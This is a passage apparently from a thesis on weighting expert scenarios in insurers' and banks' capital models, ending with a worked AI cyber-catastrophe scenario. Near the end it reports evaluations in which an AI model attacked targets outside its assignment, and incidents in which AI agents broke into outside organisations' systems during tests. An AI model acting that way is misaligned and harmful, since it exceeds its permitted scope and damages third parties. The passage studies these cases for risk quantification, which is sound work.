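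A firm could also exploit the rule. If the supervisor required a probability of 1% for losses of at least 233, the example insurer would already comply. It could then cap the losses in its model at 233, which would reduce its ES from 267 to 233, and still comply. The thesis argues that such a crude change is unlikely because firms also use their models for pricing and others check them, but those checks would have to catch subtler changes too.

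The method minimises the change in probabilities. The Swiss Finance Institute claims that it keeps any increase in capital to the minimum necessary, but a small change in probabilities can raise capital a lot. Suppose a model gives a loss of 100,000 a probability of 0.001%, and the supervisor requires 0.01%. The relative entropy is only 0.00014, about a twentieth of that in the running example, but the ES rises from about 370 to 1,260. The thesis proves that small changes in relative entropy have small effects on ES, but only for losses with an upper limit, and ES can still jump a lot if that limit is very high.

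The minimum probabilities are still judgments. If the model already gives an event a reasonable probability, many disagreements about the minimum don't change the result. If the model gives the event almost no probability, the supervisor's minimum determines the result, much as the supervisor's weight does in the Swiss formula. If the minimum probability of losses of at least 1,000 were 0.1%, the example insurer's ES would be 344, and if it were 1%, the ES would be 1,010. The Swiss formula gives 343 and 1,000 for a loss of 1,000 with the same two weights.

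## Expert scenarios inside the internal models of banks and insurers

The Swiss formula and the minimum-divergence adjustment both change a loss distribution after the firm has produced it. A firm with an internal model can also include scenarios while it builds the model, which gives it more control over how the model represents a bad year.

### Drawing from ordinary and stressed markets

In the 1990s, banks ran stress tests alongside their value-at-risk (VaR) models without giving the scenarios probabilities. Jeremy Berkowitz, who worked at the US Federal Reserve Board, objected in *A Coherent Framework for Stress-Testing* (1999) that this left a bank with two forecasts of its losses and no way to combine them. A scenario might bankrupt the bank but be too unlikely to matter. Berkowitz had heard that some firms largely ignored their stress tests for this reason.

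Berkowitz proposed giving each scenario a probability and building it into the bank's market model. Such a model has a distribution for risk factors, such as share prices and interest rates, and a set of pricing rules that turn those factors into the value of the bank's portfolio. Berkowitz's version randomly makes each simulated period ordinary or stressed. With a scenario weight of 1%, it draws the risk factors from the ordinary distribution 99% of the time and from a stressed distribution 1% of the time, and applies the same pricing rules in both cases. A bank with several scenarios uses several stressed distributions, each with its own weight.

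The Swiss formula is also a mixture, but it adds a fixed loss to the finished distribution. Berkowitz's stressed distribution can have larger swings and higher correlations as well as lower share prices, and the model revalues any options the bank holds. Berkowitz's method can therefore include the extra uncertainty of a stressed year, which the Swiss formula leaves out.

Berkowitz also claimed to prove that the best forecast is generally not a weighted average of the ordinary and stressed forecasts. This is hard to reconcile with his proposal. If the computer draws from the two distributions in a ratio of 99 to 1 and uses the same pricing rules, the resulting loss distribution is exactly the 99-to-1 weighted average of the ordinary and stressed loss distributions. The banks lacked the weight needed to compute this average.

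He suggested that the weight could change with market conditions, for example according to

p = eˢ ÷ (1 + eˢ), with s = a + b × (last period's market movement − its average)

If a is −4.6, the crash probability after an average period is about 1%. A market movement that adds 1.5 to s raises the probability to about 4.3%. Berkowitz warned that supervisors would find the model much harder to review if managers instead changed the probability at their own discretion.

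He thought a strong argument for his approach was that it would give the bank a single forecast to backtest, meaning to compare with what later happened. Backtesting works for ordinary losses but hardly at all for the weights, because ten years without a crash barely help to distinguish an annual crash probability of 1% from one of 0.1%.

Not everyone wanted to merge stress tests with risk models. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Stress Tests* (2005) presented the tests as a useful complement to the models, which do not easily capture unlikely events.

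### Operational risk at banks

Banks used expert scenarios most extensively in their capital models for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, failed systems, human error, lawsuits and outside events such as fires. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, let them calculate this capital with their own models under the Advanced Measurement Approach in its Basel II rules. The capital had to cover the one-year 99.9% VaR, a loss that the bank should exceed only once in 1,000 years.

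Most banks had only a few years of loss records. Records from other banks helped, but they typically leave out some of the banks that collapsed (Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2009, *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*). The Committee therefore required four inputs: the bank's own losses, relevant losses elsewhere, scenarios, and an assessment of the bank's business environment and controls. It did not prescribe how to combine them.

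The scenarios usually came from workshops. Dutta and Babbel (2010), in *Scenario Analysis in the Measurement of Operational Risk Capital*, give the example of a workshop where managers discuss a loss at another bank. An employee there had promised to buy back convertible bonds from clients at a set price, and the bank lost $200 million when the market fell. The managers discuss whether something similar could happen at their own bank, how much it would cost and how often it might happen.

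### From two answers to a capital figure

Suppose a bank's experts expect an operational loss above $1 million once a year and one above $10 million once in 20 years. The first estimate sets the frequency at an average of one loss above $1 million a year. The yearly number of these losses follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events.

The second answer sets the severity curve, which describes how large a loss is once it happens. A common choice is the Pareto curve. If x is the loss in millions of dollars, the chance that a loss above $1 million also exceeds x is

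P(X > x) = x^(−γ)

One in 20 of these losses exceeds $10 million, so the tail index γ satisfies 10^(−γ) = 1/20, which gives γ = 1.30. A lower index means very large losses are more common.

The bank can now estimate its 99.9% VaR. In such an extreme year, a single loss usually makes up nearly all of the total, so the VaR is roughly the size of loss that the bank exceeds once in 1,000 years:

1,000^(1/γ) = 1,000^(1/1.30) ≈ 202

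The bank therefore needs about $202 million. The next table changes only the second answer.

| Losses above $10 million | Tail index γ | 99.9% VaR |
|---|---|---|
| once in 40 years | 1.60 | $75 million |
| once in 20 years | 1.30 | $202 million |
| once in 10 years | 1.00 | $1 billion |
| once in 5 years | 0.70 | $19.6 billion |

Experts could easily disagree about whether such a loss comes once in 10 years or once in 20, and here that disagreement changes the capital by a factor of five. The curve extrapolates from an answer about fairly common losses to a loss that comes once in 1,000 years, which greatly magnifies any error. At an index of 1 or less, the average loss is infinite, so the bank could not calculate an ES.

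The bank could also ask the experts about larger losses. Suppose they expect a loss above $100 million once in 500 years, and the bank applies the Pareto curve only beyond that point. The VaR then falls from $200 million to $154 million as the index rises from 1.0 to 1.6. The shape of the curve matters much less, but the result depends on whether anyone can judge what happens once in 500 years.

Banks then had to combine these answers with their loss records. *Scenario analysis modelling*, a book chapter published by Risk.net, distinguishes such hybrid models from those based on scenarios alone. Suppose a bank estimates an index of 1.30 from the experts' answers and 1.60 from its own records. It needs $117 million in capital if it averages the two indices, but $138 million if it calculates capital from each source and averages the amounts.

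Dutta and Babbel found that banks often used scenarios in arbitrary ways. Some banks calculated one VaR from scenarios and another from loss records, then picked a number in between. Others asked for a likely loss and a worst case, and treated them as the 50th and 99th percentiles of the severity curve.

### Blending experts with loss records

In *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data*, Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007) proposed a more principled way to combine the sources. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and updates it as evidence arrives. Industry data provide the starting range for, say, the number of losses per year. The bank then updates it with its own records and its experts' estimates, giving more weight to the more precise sources.

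In their example, the industry average is 0.5 losses a year, and there is a two-thirds chance that a given bank's true rate lies between 0.25 and 0.75. One expert estimates 0.7 for this bank, with a typical error of half the true value. The bank's loss counts are simulated with a true rate of 0.6. The first four years have no losses, and all 15 years together have ten. The formulas give these estimates:

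| Sources | After 4 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own records | 0 | 0.67 |
| Own records and industry data | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Own records, industry data and the expert | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The expert helps most when the bank has little data. Even an expert who wrongly estimates 0.4 brings the four-year figure to 0.38, which is closer to the truth than the 0.32 without an expert. But this result comes from a single simulated series, and the expert's error is fairly small.

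Blending also stabilises the severity curve. In a second example, the true tail index is 4. The estimate from the first three simulated losses alone is 7.3, while the blended estimate is 4.8. At one loss a year, the loss exceeded once in 1,000 years is 2.6 times the minimum recorded loss using the records alone, 4.2 times using the blend, and 5.6 times using the true index. Lambrigger and colleagues estimate the parameters but do not calculate a bank's capital.

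This method assumes that experts are right on average and form their opinions without looking at the bank's losses. Lambrigger and colleagues note that perhaps only a regulator, who sees the whole market, could recognise a bias in the experts' opinions. The formulas also treat experts as independent, so a large enough panel would make the estimate certain. Lambrigger and colleagues doubt this would happen in practice, because experts tend to make similar errors.

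A less obvious problem is that experts can have very little influence when a bank has recorded many ordinary losses. In one version of the model, the logarithms of losses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and an expert estimates its centre with a typical error of ξ. The expert's estimate then counts as much as (σ/ξ)² recorded losses. With σ = 2 and ξ = 0.5, that is 16 losses, so at a bank with 1,600 recorded losses the estimate has a weight of about 1%. This is reasonable if small and large losses follow the same curve, but banks use scenarios partly because they doubt this.

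The bank can avoid this by modelling only losses above a high threshold, as *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory* (Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2009) does. It then has few records, so the experts' opinions matter more. Lambrigger and colleagues thought this earlier model could be too sensitive to those opinions.

### Dutta and Babbel's change of measure

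According to Dutta and Babbel, early attempts to put scenarios into loss models typically produced absurd results, such as capital of 1,000 times the firm's value. They attributed these results to a simple error in frequency. If a bank has five years of records and adds a loss that its experts expect once in ten years, the model treats it as a once-in-five-years loss. In the Pareto example, doubling the frequency raises the VaR from $1 billion to $19.6 billion.

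Their own method starts with a curve fitted to the bank's past losses. Each scenario has a range of losses and a frequency. The bank simulates enough years to match the longest scenario period and counts the losses in each range. If a range has too few, the bank draws more losses from that range and fits the curve again. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the median capital figure. Like the minimum-divergence adjustment, the method raises a scenario's probability if the model sets it too low, but never lowers it.

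An example with altered data from a financial institution illustrates the steps. One scenario is a loss of between $88,235 and $588,235 once every five years, or 12.4 such losses in the 62 simulated years. Two milder scenarios overlap with this range and raise the required number to 17. The simulated sample contains only five losses in this range, so the institution adds 12.

The main test used real losses and 16 scenarios from a major financial institution, which Dutta and Babbel do not name. They fitted five standard severity curves, and statistical tests could not reject any of them. They then calculated what they call the change of measure, the new probability of a range of losses divided by the old one. For the most severe scenario, the results were as follows:

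| Severity curve | Only this scenario added | All 16 scenarios added |
|---|---|---|
| Loglogistic | 1.16 | 2.67 |
| Burr | 1.71 | 8.76 |
| Generalised Pareto | 2.03 | 10.02 |
| GB2 | 4.11 | 24.17 |
| Lognormal | 2.82 | 33.97 |

The same 16 scenarios made these losses about three times as likely under one curve and 34 times as likely under another. Dutta and Babbel used confidential data and report no capital figures that include the scenarios, so the effect on capital is unknown.

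The table also shows a side effect of refitting the whole curve. The most severe scenario requires the same number of losses in both columns, but under the lognormal curve its factor is 12 times as large when the other scenarios are included. Adding moderate losses makes the curve's tail heavier, so much larger losses also become more likely. The minimum-divergence adjustment avoids this because it raises probabilities only inside the named event.

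Dutta and Babbel preferred the loglogistic curve because the scenarios changed it least. That is a good reason only if the scenarios are realistic. Dutta and Babbel acknowledged that a large change to the curve could mean that the model is wrong, that the scenario is nearly impossible, or that the risk is too large for a bank to cover with capital. The calculation cannot show which of these applies. Babbel later published a note answering readers' questions about the justification for the method.

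The method also needs plenty of loss records and cannot use scenarios alone. Dutta and Babbel warn that the results may become unstable if the number of scenarios exceeds 5–10% of the number of losses the bank has in a year.

### Why the Basel Committee gave up on internal models

In its 2011 guidelines, the Basel Committee still expected banks' methods for operational risk to converge over time. By March 2016, it wanted to abolish the Advanced Measurement Approach. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) cites the complexity of the approach and the wide range of modelling practices, which made banks hard to compare and undermined confidence in their capital ratios. A single standard formula would replace the internal models and, according to a Basel Committee press release (2016), the three existing simpler approaches.

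The Committee's summary of its reasons does not mention scenarios. Chartis Research, a risk analysis firm, thought the Committee disliked the many ways banks combined the four required inputs, including scenarios. Dutta and Babbel describe banks choosing a figure somewhere between two others, which supports this reading.

Scenario judgment was probably one of several reasons why banks reported different capital. Even without scenarios, two banks with identical losses could have reported very different capital, because several curves can fit the same loss records and diverge widely at the 1-in-1,000-year level, a problem that better scenario workshops would not have solved.

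The first version of the new formula combined figures from a bank's financial statements with its past losses. *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope, 2016) tested this version on hypothetical and realistic cases and found that it did not respond properly to changes in a bank's risk. *Revised SMA could allow banks to ignore past op risk losses* (Risk.net) reported on a leaked revision that would let national regulators leave out past losses. The article also cited an industry survey's estimate that the first version could have raised operational-risk capital by 75%.

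The final standard of December 2017 kept that option. It sets required capital at 12% of the first €1 billion of a "business indicator", based mainly on income, plus 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. A multiplier based on ten years of losses can adjust the result, but national authorities may fix it at 1, as the European Union did. With the multiplier at 1, a bank with an indicator of €5 billion must hold €720 million, whether or not its experts consider a billion-euro fraud plausible. Banks still use scenarios in their own risk assessments and in stress tests, neither of which requires combining the scenarios with a severity curve.

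### Expert judgment under Solvency II

European insurers can still use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The Solvency II Directive lets insurers choose their method, but they must satisfy their supervisor that the model meets several standards. For example, managers must use the model when they make decisions, and the insurer must document its methods, validate the results and calibrate the capital figure to a 99.5% value-at-risk (VaR).

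The EU's detailed rules of 2015 also cover expert judgment. Assumptions must come from people with relevant knowledge and experience of the risks, and the insurer must tell those who use the assumptions how reliable they are and what limits they have. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, asks insurers in its guidelines to document important judgments, have independent experts review them and test how much they affect the results. It also asks insurers to identify circumstances in which they would consider an assumption false.

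This last requirement is hard to meet for scenario weights, since even after Covid-19 no one could tell whether the Swiss pandemic weight was right. A supervisor can much more easily check how the experts reached a weight than whether it is right.

Sensitivity tests are more useful because they identify the judgments that matter. If a test shows that a small change in one scenario's weight would triple the 99.5% VaR, as it can for the example insurer, the supervisor can ask for a margin of safety.

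### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have many records of individual attacks but few of events that hit thousands of customers at once. The best-known examples are the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 and the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024. Technology also changes so quickly that a record from 2017 may be a poor guide to current risks.

Many insurers use specialist catastrophe models for cyber risk. The modeller starts with a catalogue of possible events, such as an outage at a large cloud provider or self-spreading malware, and gives each an annual frequency. The model identifies which customers depend on the affected provider or software, estimates their claims and simulates thousands of possible years. The result looks like an ordinary loss distribution, but it is largely a collection of scenarios weighted by frequency.

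A detailed catalogue can improve the loss estimates considerably, because an insurer can find out which cloud providers its customers use. But the frequencies of the largest events still depend on expert judgment, because dividing a cloud outage into 500 variants adds no evidence about how often cloud providers fail.

### Lloyd's disaster scenarios

Lloyd's of London, an insurance market of dozens of underwriting groups called syndicates, keeps its prescribed scenarios separate from its capital model. Syndicates estimate their losses from a common set of "realistic disaster scenarios", which has included a hurricane in Florida, an earthquake in California, terrorist attacks and cyber attacks. Lloyd's sets their capital requirements by adding a margin to a 99.5% VaR from internal models.

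Because all syndicates use the same events, Lloyd's can add up their losses to see whether too many of them insure the same coast or city, without needing a probability for each event. The scenarios can also help check the models, like the Swiss scenarios that did not count towards capital.

### Probabilities in Lloyd's systemic-risk studies

Lloyd's has also published studies of systemic risks with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, and these do attach probabilities to scenarios. They estimate the loss of world economic output over five years at three levels of severity (major, severe and extreme). Lloyd's defines the probability as the chance that the scenario happens within the next five years.

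For each scenario, the studies give an average loss across the three severities and an expected loss, which is the average loss multiplied by the scenario's probability. Dividing the expected loss by the average loss therefore gives the probability. Lloyd's published both figures for a cyber attack on a major payments system and for economic stagnation. The remaining figures appeared in Insurance Journal (2023) for extreme weather that disrupts food and water supplies, in Insurance Business' *Human pandemic could slash global GDP by up to 6.4%* for a pandemic, and in Delaney's (2025) *Lloyd's space weather scenario sees $2.4 trillion economic impact* for space weather.

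| Scenario | Average loss | Expected loss | Implied five-year probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | $5 trillion | $711 billion | 14% |
| Cyber attack | $3.5 trillion | $140 billion | 4% |
| Pandemic | $13.6 trillion | $396 billion | 2.9% |
| Economic stagnation | $5.2 trillion | $62 billion | 1.2% |
| Solar storm | $2.4 trillion | $17 billion | 0.7% |

The pandemic figure is equivalent to about 0.6% a year, compared with the 1% the Swiss office used in 2006. The two scenarios describe different pandemics, so both numbers could be reasonable.

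An expected loss is useful for comparing risks, but it is a poor guide to how much capital to hold because it averages over good and bad years. A firm that held its share of the $396 billion as capital would have about 3% of what it needed in the study's average pandemic.

The published probabilities for extreme weather are inconsistent. CIR Magazine's *Lloyd’s tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of extreme weather events* gives 2.29% for the major version, 1.10% for the severe one and 0.30% for the extreme one, and describes these as five-year probabilities. They add up to 3.7%, but the expected loss implies 14%. The magazine also labels the three events as 1-in-50, 1-in-100 and 1-in-300-year events, so the percentages look more like annual probabilities. However, three separate annual risks of this size would give about 17% over five years, which does not match the 14% either.

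This matters if someone wants to use the number as a scenario weight. A five-year probability of 3.7% is about 0.75% a year, and 14% is about 3% a year. For a loss of 1,000, the Swiss formula gives an expected shortfall of 828 at the lower probability and 1,109 at the higher one.

The stagnation study implies a much smaller probability for its worst case. Losses range from $4.6 trillion to $17 trillion, with a probability-weighted average of $5.2 trillion. The worst case can therefore account for at most about 5% of the scenario's total probability, or no more than roughly once in 9,000 years. Lloyd's based its probabilities on scenario modelling and historical studies. Economic history is far too short to establish a frequency that low, so this estimate must rest mainly on the modelling and the judgments behind it.

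## Weighting an AI catastrophe scenario step by step

Lloyd's has published a five-year probability for a major cyber attack. By late 2026, British supervisors had used one scenario involving AI and announced another, but no insurance or bank supervisor appears to have published an annual probability for such a scenario.

### What supervisors have prescribed

In May 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, ran a new kind of stress test. Over three weeks it sent general insurers news of an unfolding crisis, and they had to keep updating their loss estimates. The five scenarios were a hurricane, an earthquake, a British windstorm, a market downturn and a cyber attack through a software supply chain (Lister, 2026, *Final inject completes the PRA DyGIST exercise*).

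CyberCube, which sells cyber risk models, followed the cyber attack in its *PRA DyGIST 2026 Response Center*. The attacker used AI to make its deception more convincing and compromised a software company. It then sent the company's manufacturing customers an update containing ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Factories in North America and Europe stopped production. In the second week, the disruption spread to industries that depend on those factories, such as energy, retail and transport, and shares in the affected sectors fell further.

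AI therefore already appears in a prescribed scenario, but only as a detail of how the attacker got in. The insurers' losses would have been the same if the attacker had deceived its victims without AI.

The supervisor tested 25 insurers, including the Lloyd's market, and none fell below its capital requirement, according to Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026). The exercise was mainly meant to show how insurers manage a crisis, and it needed no scenario weights. Insurers relied heavily on judgment and differed considerably in how they assessed cyber losses.

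An earlier British test suggests that insurers would choose widely differing weights if a supervisor let them. The same authority gave 17 insurers and 21 Lloyd's syndicates three cyber scenarios: a cloud outage, a theft of data and a widespread ransomware attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Regulator Stress Test Highlights Cyber Insurance Concerns* reports that the firms disagreed widely about how likely the scenarios were, though less so for ransomware. The authority warned that this disagreement could make their capital figures harder to compare.

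The next AI scenario will test firms' operations. The Bank of England plans to include frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, in its 2027 test of how financial firms would cope with cyber attacks and restore their services (Business Quarter, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*, 2026). It has also discussed AI turmoil as a possible subject for its next exercise covering the whole financial system, but had not decided by October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

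Supervisors elsewhere seem to be at an earlier stage. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) made AI's effect on insurers' cyber resilience one of its monitoring themes for the year in its *Global Insurance Market Report 2026 mid year update* (2026). The US Federal Reserve tested 32 banks against a severe global recession (InsuranceNewsNet, *Federal Reserve Board finalizes hypothetical scenarios for its annual stress test*, 2026). American state regulators planned a pilot on insurers' own use of AI (Hilton, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, 2025). The pilot may well be useful, but it does not produce a loss scenario.

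### Exclusions and dedicated cover

Insurers have mostly responded to AI by changing what they cover. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms.

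Other insurers sell AI cover. Munich Re has insured companies against underperforming AI models since 2018, and the start-up Armilla began offering similar cover with Lloyd's insurers in 2025. These policies mainly cover mistakes by one company's AI tool. An insurer can price that risk partly by testing the tool, but it cannot price the risk of an attack on thousands of customers at once in this way.

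A ransomware attack would normally fall under cyber insurance, whether or not the attacker used AI. The more important exclusion in cyber insurance is for state-backed attacks, and since 2023 Lloyd's has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging ones. To rely on such an exclusion, an insurer has to show who was behind the attack, and courts may read the wording narrowly. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, but two New Jersey courts disagreed.

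An insurer that subtracts every excluded loss from its scenario therefore assumes that it will win all such disputes. The British supervisor found that insurers varied widely in their ability to work out their losses if key exclusions failed.

### Defining the attack and its cost

To see what a weight for an AI scenario would involve, suppose the example insurer also sells cyber cover. The event class is any attack within the next 12 months that meets three conditions:

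- The attacker spreads malicious code through a software product that its users trust.
- The attack would have failed, or would never have started, without AI.
- The insurer loses at least 1,000, in millions of francs, after reinsurance.

The next step is to check whether a loss of this size is plausible. Suppose the insurer covers 40,000 businesses against cyber attacks and 4,000 of them use the product. Of these, 2,400 install the malicious update and 1,600 shut down their systems as a precaution. Another 2,000 customers do not use the product but lose business because their suppliers do. The figures are illustrative, except for the share that reinsurance pays.

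| Part of the loss | Calculation | Millions of francs |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with infected systems | 2,400 × 1.2 | 2,880 |
| Customers that shut down as a precaution | 1,600 × 0.2 | 320 |
| Customers whose suppliers stop | 2,000 × 0.1 | 200 |
| Claims before reinsurance | sum of the above | 3,400 |
| Claims after reinsurance | 28% × 3,400 | 952 |
| Fall in the insurer's investments | assumed | 50 |
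| Total | 952 + 50 | about 1,000 |

The 28% comes from the British test, in which reinsurance reduced losses by about 72% across all the insured events. Those events included hurricanes and earthquakes, so the share may be quite different for a cyber attack. If reinsurance paid only half, the insurer would lose 1,750.

CyberCube pointed to the length of the outage and what the policies would cover as important uncertainties. If a longer outage doubled the average claim from infected customers, the loss would rise to about 1,810. Whether a policy pays for a precautionary shutdown depends on its wording. If no policy did, the loss would fall to about 910.

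An insurer can reduce some of this uncertainty by asking its customers what software they use and by reading its own policies. In the British test, several insurers had trouble getting enough detail about their customers' technology and suppliers.

### Four conditional steps

The probability is much harder to estimate. The table splits it into four conditional steps. The range for the first step comes from a count of past attacks, and the ranges for the other three are illustrative.

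| Step | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use trusted software to disrupt about 1,000 businesses or more during the year | 4% | 50% | two cases in nine years |
| The attack depends on AI | 30% | 90% | judgment, with hardly any data |
| Many of the insurer's customers rely on the product | 10% | 20% | judgment, which customer records could improve |
| The insurer loses at least 1,000 | 10% | 30% | judgment, which loss models could improve |
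| All four | 0.012% | 2.7% | product of the steps |

The two cases are NotPetya, which spread from an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and the Kaseya attack of 2021, in which criminals used IT management software to install ransomware at up to 1,500 businesses. Two cases between 2017 and 2025 are compatible, at 90% confidence, with an average of 0.04 to 0.7 attacks a year, which means a 4% to 50% chance of at least one in a given year.

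Even this count depends on which events qualify. It leaves out the SolarWinds attack of 2020, which reached thousands of organisations but was carried out for espionage, and the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which was not an attack. Including CrowdStrike would change the range to 9–58%.

The nearest thing to data for the second step is a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct. In it, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. This measures how many firms are worried rather than the share of future attacks that will depend on AI, which investigators may be unable to determine even after the attacks happen.

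The insurer could also look for the probability in a cyber catastrophe model. *Cyber catastrophe modeling for DyGIST* (Lister, Lawrence and Ali) explains how Moody's matches a described attack to similar events in its catalogue of simulated events. Clients can then run the matching events against their own policies. Adding up the annual frequencies of all the matching events would give a weight, but the matching is meant to estimate a loss. After a large Amazon cloud outage in October 2025, Moody's gave clients a weighted selection of events. Those weights could not have been annual probabilities, because the outage had already happened.

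### The capital figure

In the earlier table for a loss of 1,000, the weights closest to the two ends of the range are 0.01%, where the 99% ES is 274, and 3%, where it is 1,109. The insurer would need almost no capital beyond its original 267 at the low end, and about four times that amount at the high end.

The four steps are unlikely to all be at their lowest values or all at their highest. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, its midpoint is the geometric mean, and errors in different steps are unrelated. The central weight is then 0.18%, with a 90% range of roughly 0.04% to 0.8%. The ES is 404 at the central weight and runs from about 300 to 870 across that range.

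This narrower range may understate the uncertainty, because it treats the errors in each step as unrelated. Someone who overestimates what AI can do will probably choose high values for several steps. The widths of the ranges are also misleading. The first step contributes about two-thirds of the uncertainty in this calculation, although it is the only step based on a count, because the other ranges were simply chosen to be narrower. Narrow ranges from experts also deserve some suspicion, given how inaccurate Cooke and colleagues found most of them to be.

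The weight also has to represent attacks that cost far more than 1,000. Under the earlier rule that the probability halves each time the loss doubles, splitting the central weight between losses of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 raises the ES from 404 to about 580.

Whether an insurer should include the second step, the AI condition, depends on what its model already covers. Customers will claim for an attack whether or not the attacker needed AI, so if the model leaves out attacks through trusted software, the insurer should drop the condition, which gives a weight of 0.04% to 3%. If the model already includes such attacks at their past frequency, the insurer can avoid double counting by adding only the extra attacks that AI makes possible, or by setting a minimum for the model's probability.

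### Test runs and annual probabilities

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on simulated attacks that an AI model carried out before its release. With its cyber safeguards switched off, the model sometimes completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment, more often than an earlier model did. The share of successful runs cannot be used directly as a scenario weight, because it was measured in simulations with those safeguards off.

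That share is a probability per run, and a weight is a probability per year. To get from one to the other, an insurer would need to know how many serious attempts people or AI systems will make in a year. If each attempt succeeds with probability r and there are N independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

With an illustrative success rate of 5% per attempt, the annual probability of at least one success is 5% for one attempt, 64% for 20 and over 99% for 100. If nobody makes a serious attempt, it is zero. The same test result is therefore compatible with almost any annual probability.

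Real attempts would also differ from the test. Most users cannot switch off the safeguards, and real companies have staff who may notice an intruder, but a criminal can try for months and learn from each failure. Success in a simulation also does not mean that thousands of an insurer's customers would install the malicious update.

Test results can still inform one part of the calculation, the chance that an attempt succeeds. Comparing two models on the same task is more useful than either model's success rate alone, because many of the test's artificial features affect both. If a new model succeeds much more often than its predecessor, an insurer has reason to raise the scenario's weight, though not necessarily by the same factor.

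OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed real incidents in 2026, in which their AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. These show that such intrusions can happen outside a simulation, even when no criminal is involved. But counting them as cases of the scenario would greatly overstate its frequency, because they arose from testing at a few companies and caused no insurer a loss of anything like 1,000. It would still be a mistake to ignore them, because they reveal a route to a large attack that the four steps leave out, in which nobody intends the attack.

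### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The published estimates closest to a weight for an AI catastrophe concern biology. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

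The median expert put the annual probability at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when the institute asked experts to assume that AI models had certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. With safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, it fell to 0.4%.

This design suits scenario aggregation well, because it gives annual probabilities and shows how they depend on a condition that others can check. For an insurer with a loss of 1,000 in such an epidemic, the Swiss formula would give the following results:

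| Situation | Annual probability | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 495 |
| AI models reach the stated capabilities | 1.5% | 1,055 |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 570 |

To combine these figures into a single weight, the insurer also needs the probability that the condition holds. If in early 2025 it had put the chance of such capabilities within the year at 10%, its weight would have been 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.3%, or 0.42%. Most of the experts expected the virology capability only after 2030. Tests by the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then indicated that a model released in April 2025 already had it. An insurer that trusted the experts' conditional answers would have had to raise its weight to 1.5% and almost double its capital within months.

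The experts might have revised the 1.5% as well. Someone who expects a capability in the 2030s may imagine it arriving with other changes, and may think it less dangerous after seeing it in an ordinary chatbot. The experts also had no way to check an annual probability of 0.3%. Their errors about timing are a reason to doubt them, although they could have misjudged the speed of AI progress and still be right about how hard it is to start an epidemic.

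### Models of AI-assisted attacks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has gone furthest in applying this kind of decomposition to cyber attacks. Its report *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) contains nine risk models. Each breaks an attack into steps from a public catalogue of attackers' techniques and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do.

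SaferAI took the estimates from a panel of experts, who could revise their answers after seeing each other's reasoning. It also used language models as simulated experts. Both groups estimated how an AI system's score on standard cyber tests would translate into changes in the four quantities. A simulation then combined the estimates and their uncertainty. The results suggested that attacks would be faster, more effective and aimed at more targets, through mechanisms that differed between models.

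The method's main advantage for an insurer is that it makes explicit that the number of attempts is missing. It also shows how moderate changes multiply. If AI raises the number of attackers by half, doubles how often each one attacks and raises the success rate by half, successful attacks become 4.5 times as frequent. This raises the central weight from 0.18% to about 0.8% and the ES from 404 to about 870.

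The link between test scores and real attacks is weaker. Nobody has recorded how much more often criminals succeed when a model's score rises by ten points, so that relationship rests on judgment. Simulated experts make it easy to collect more answers, but they were trained on much the same text and may share the same errors, so their answers should not count as independent opinions.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) uses methods from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the world, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They then rate how likely and how severe each path is, and record their reasons. This systematic search should make omissions, such as the missing route in the four steps, less likely.

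Engineers can estimate how often a pump in a nuclear plant fails from the records of many similar pumps, and the plant's design stays largely the same for decades. AI developers release a new model every few months, and most of the steps between a capability and a catastrophe have no failure record. For those steps, the method can only organise judgments.

### Attackers who adapt

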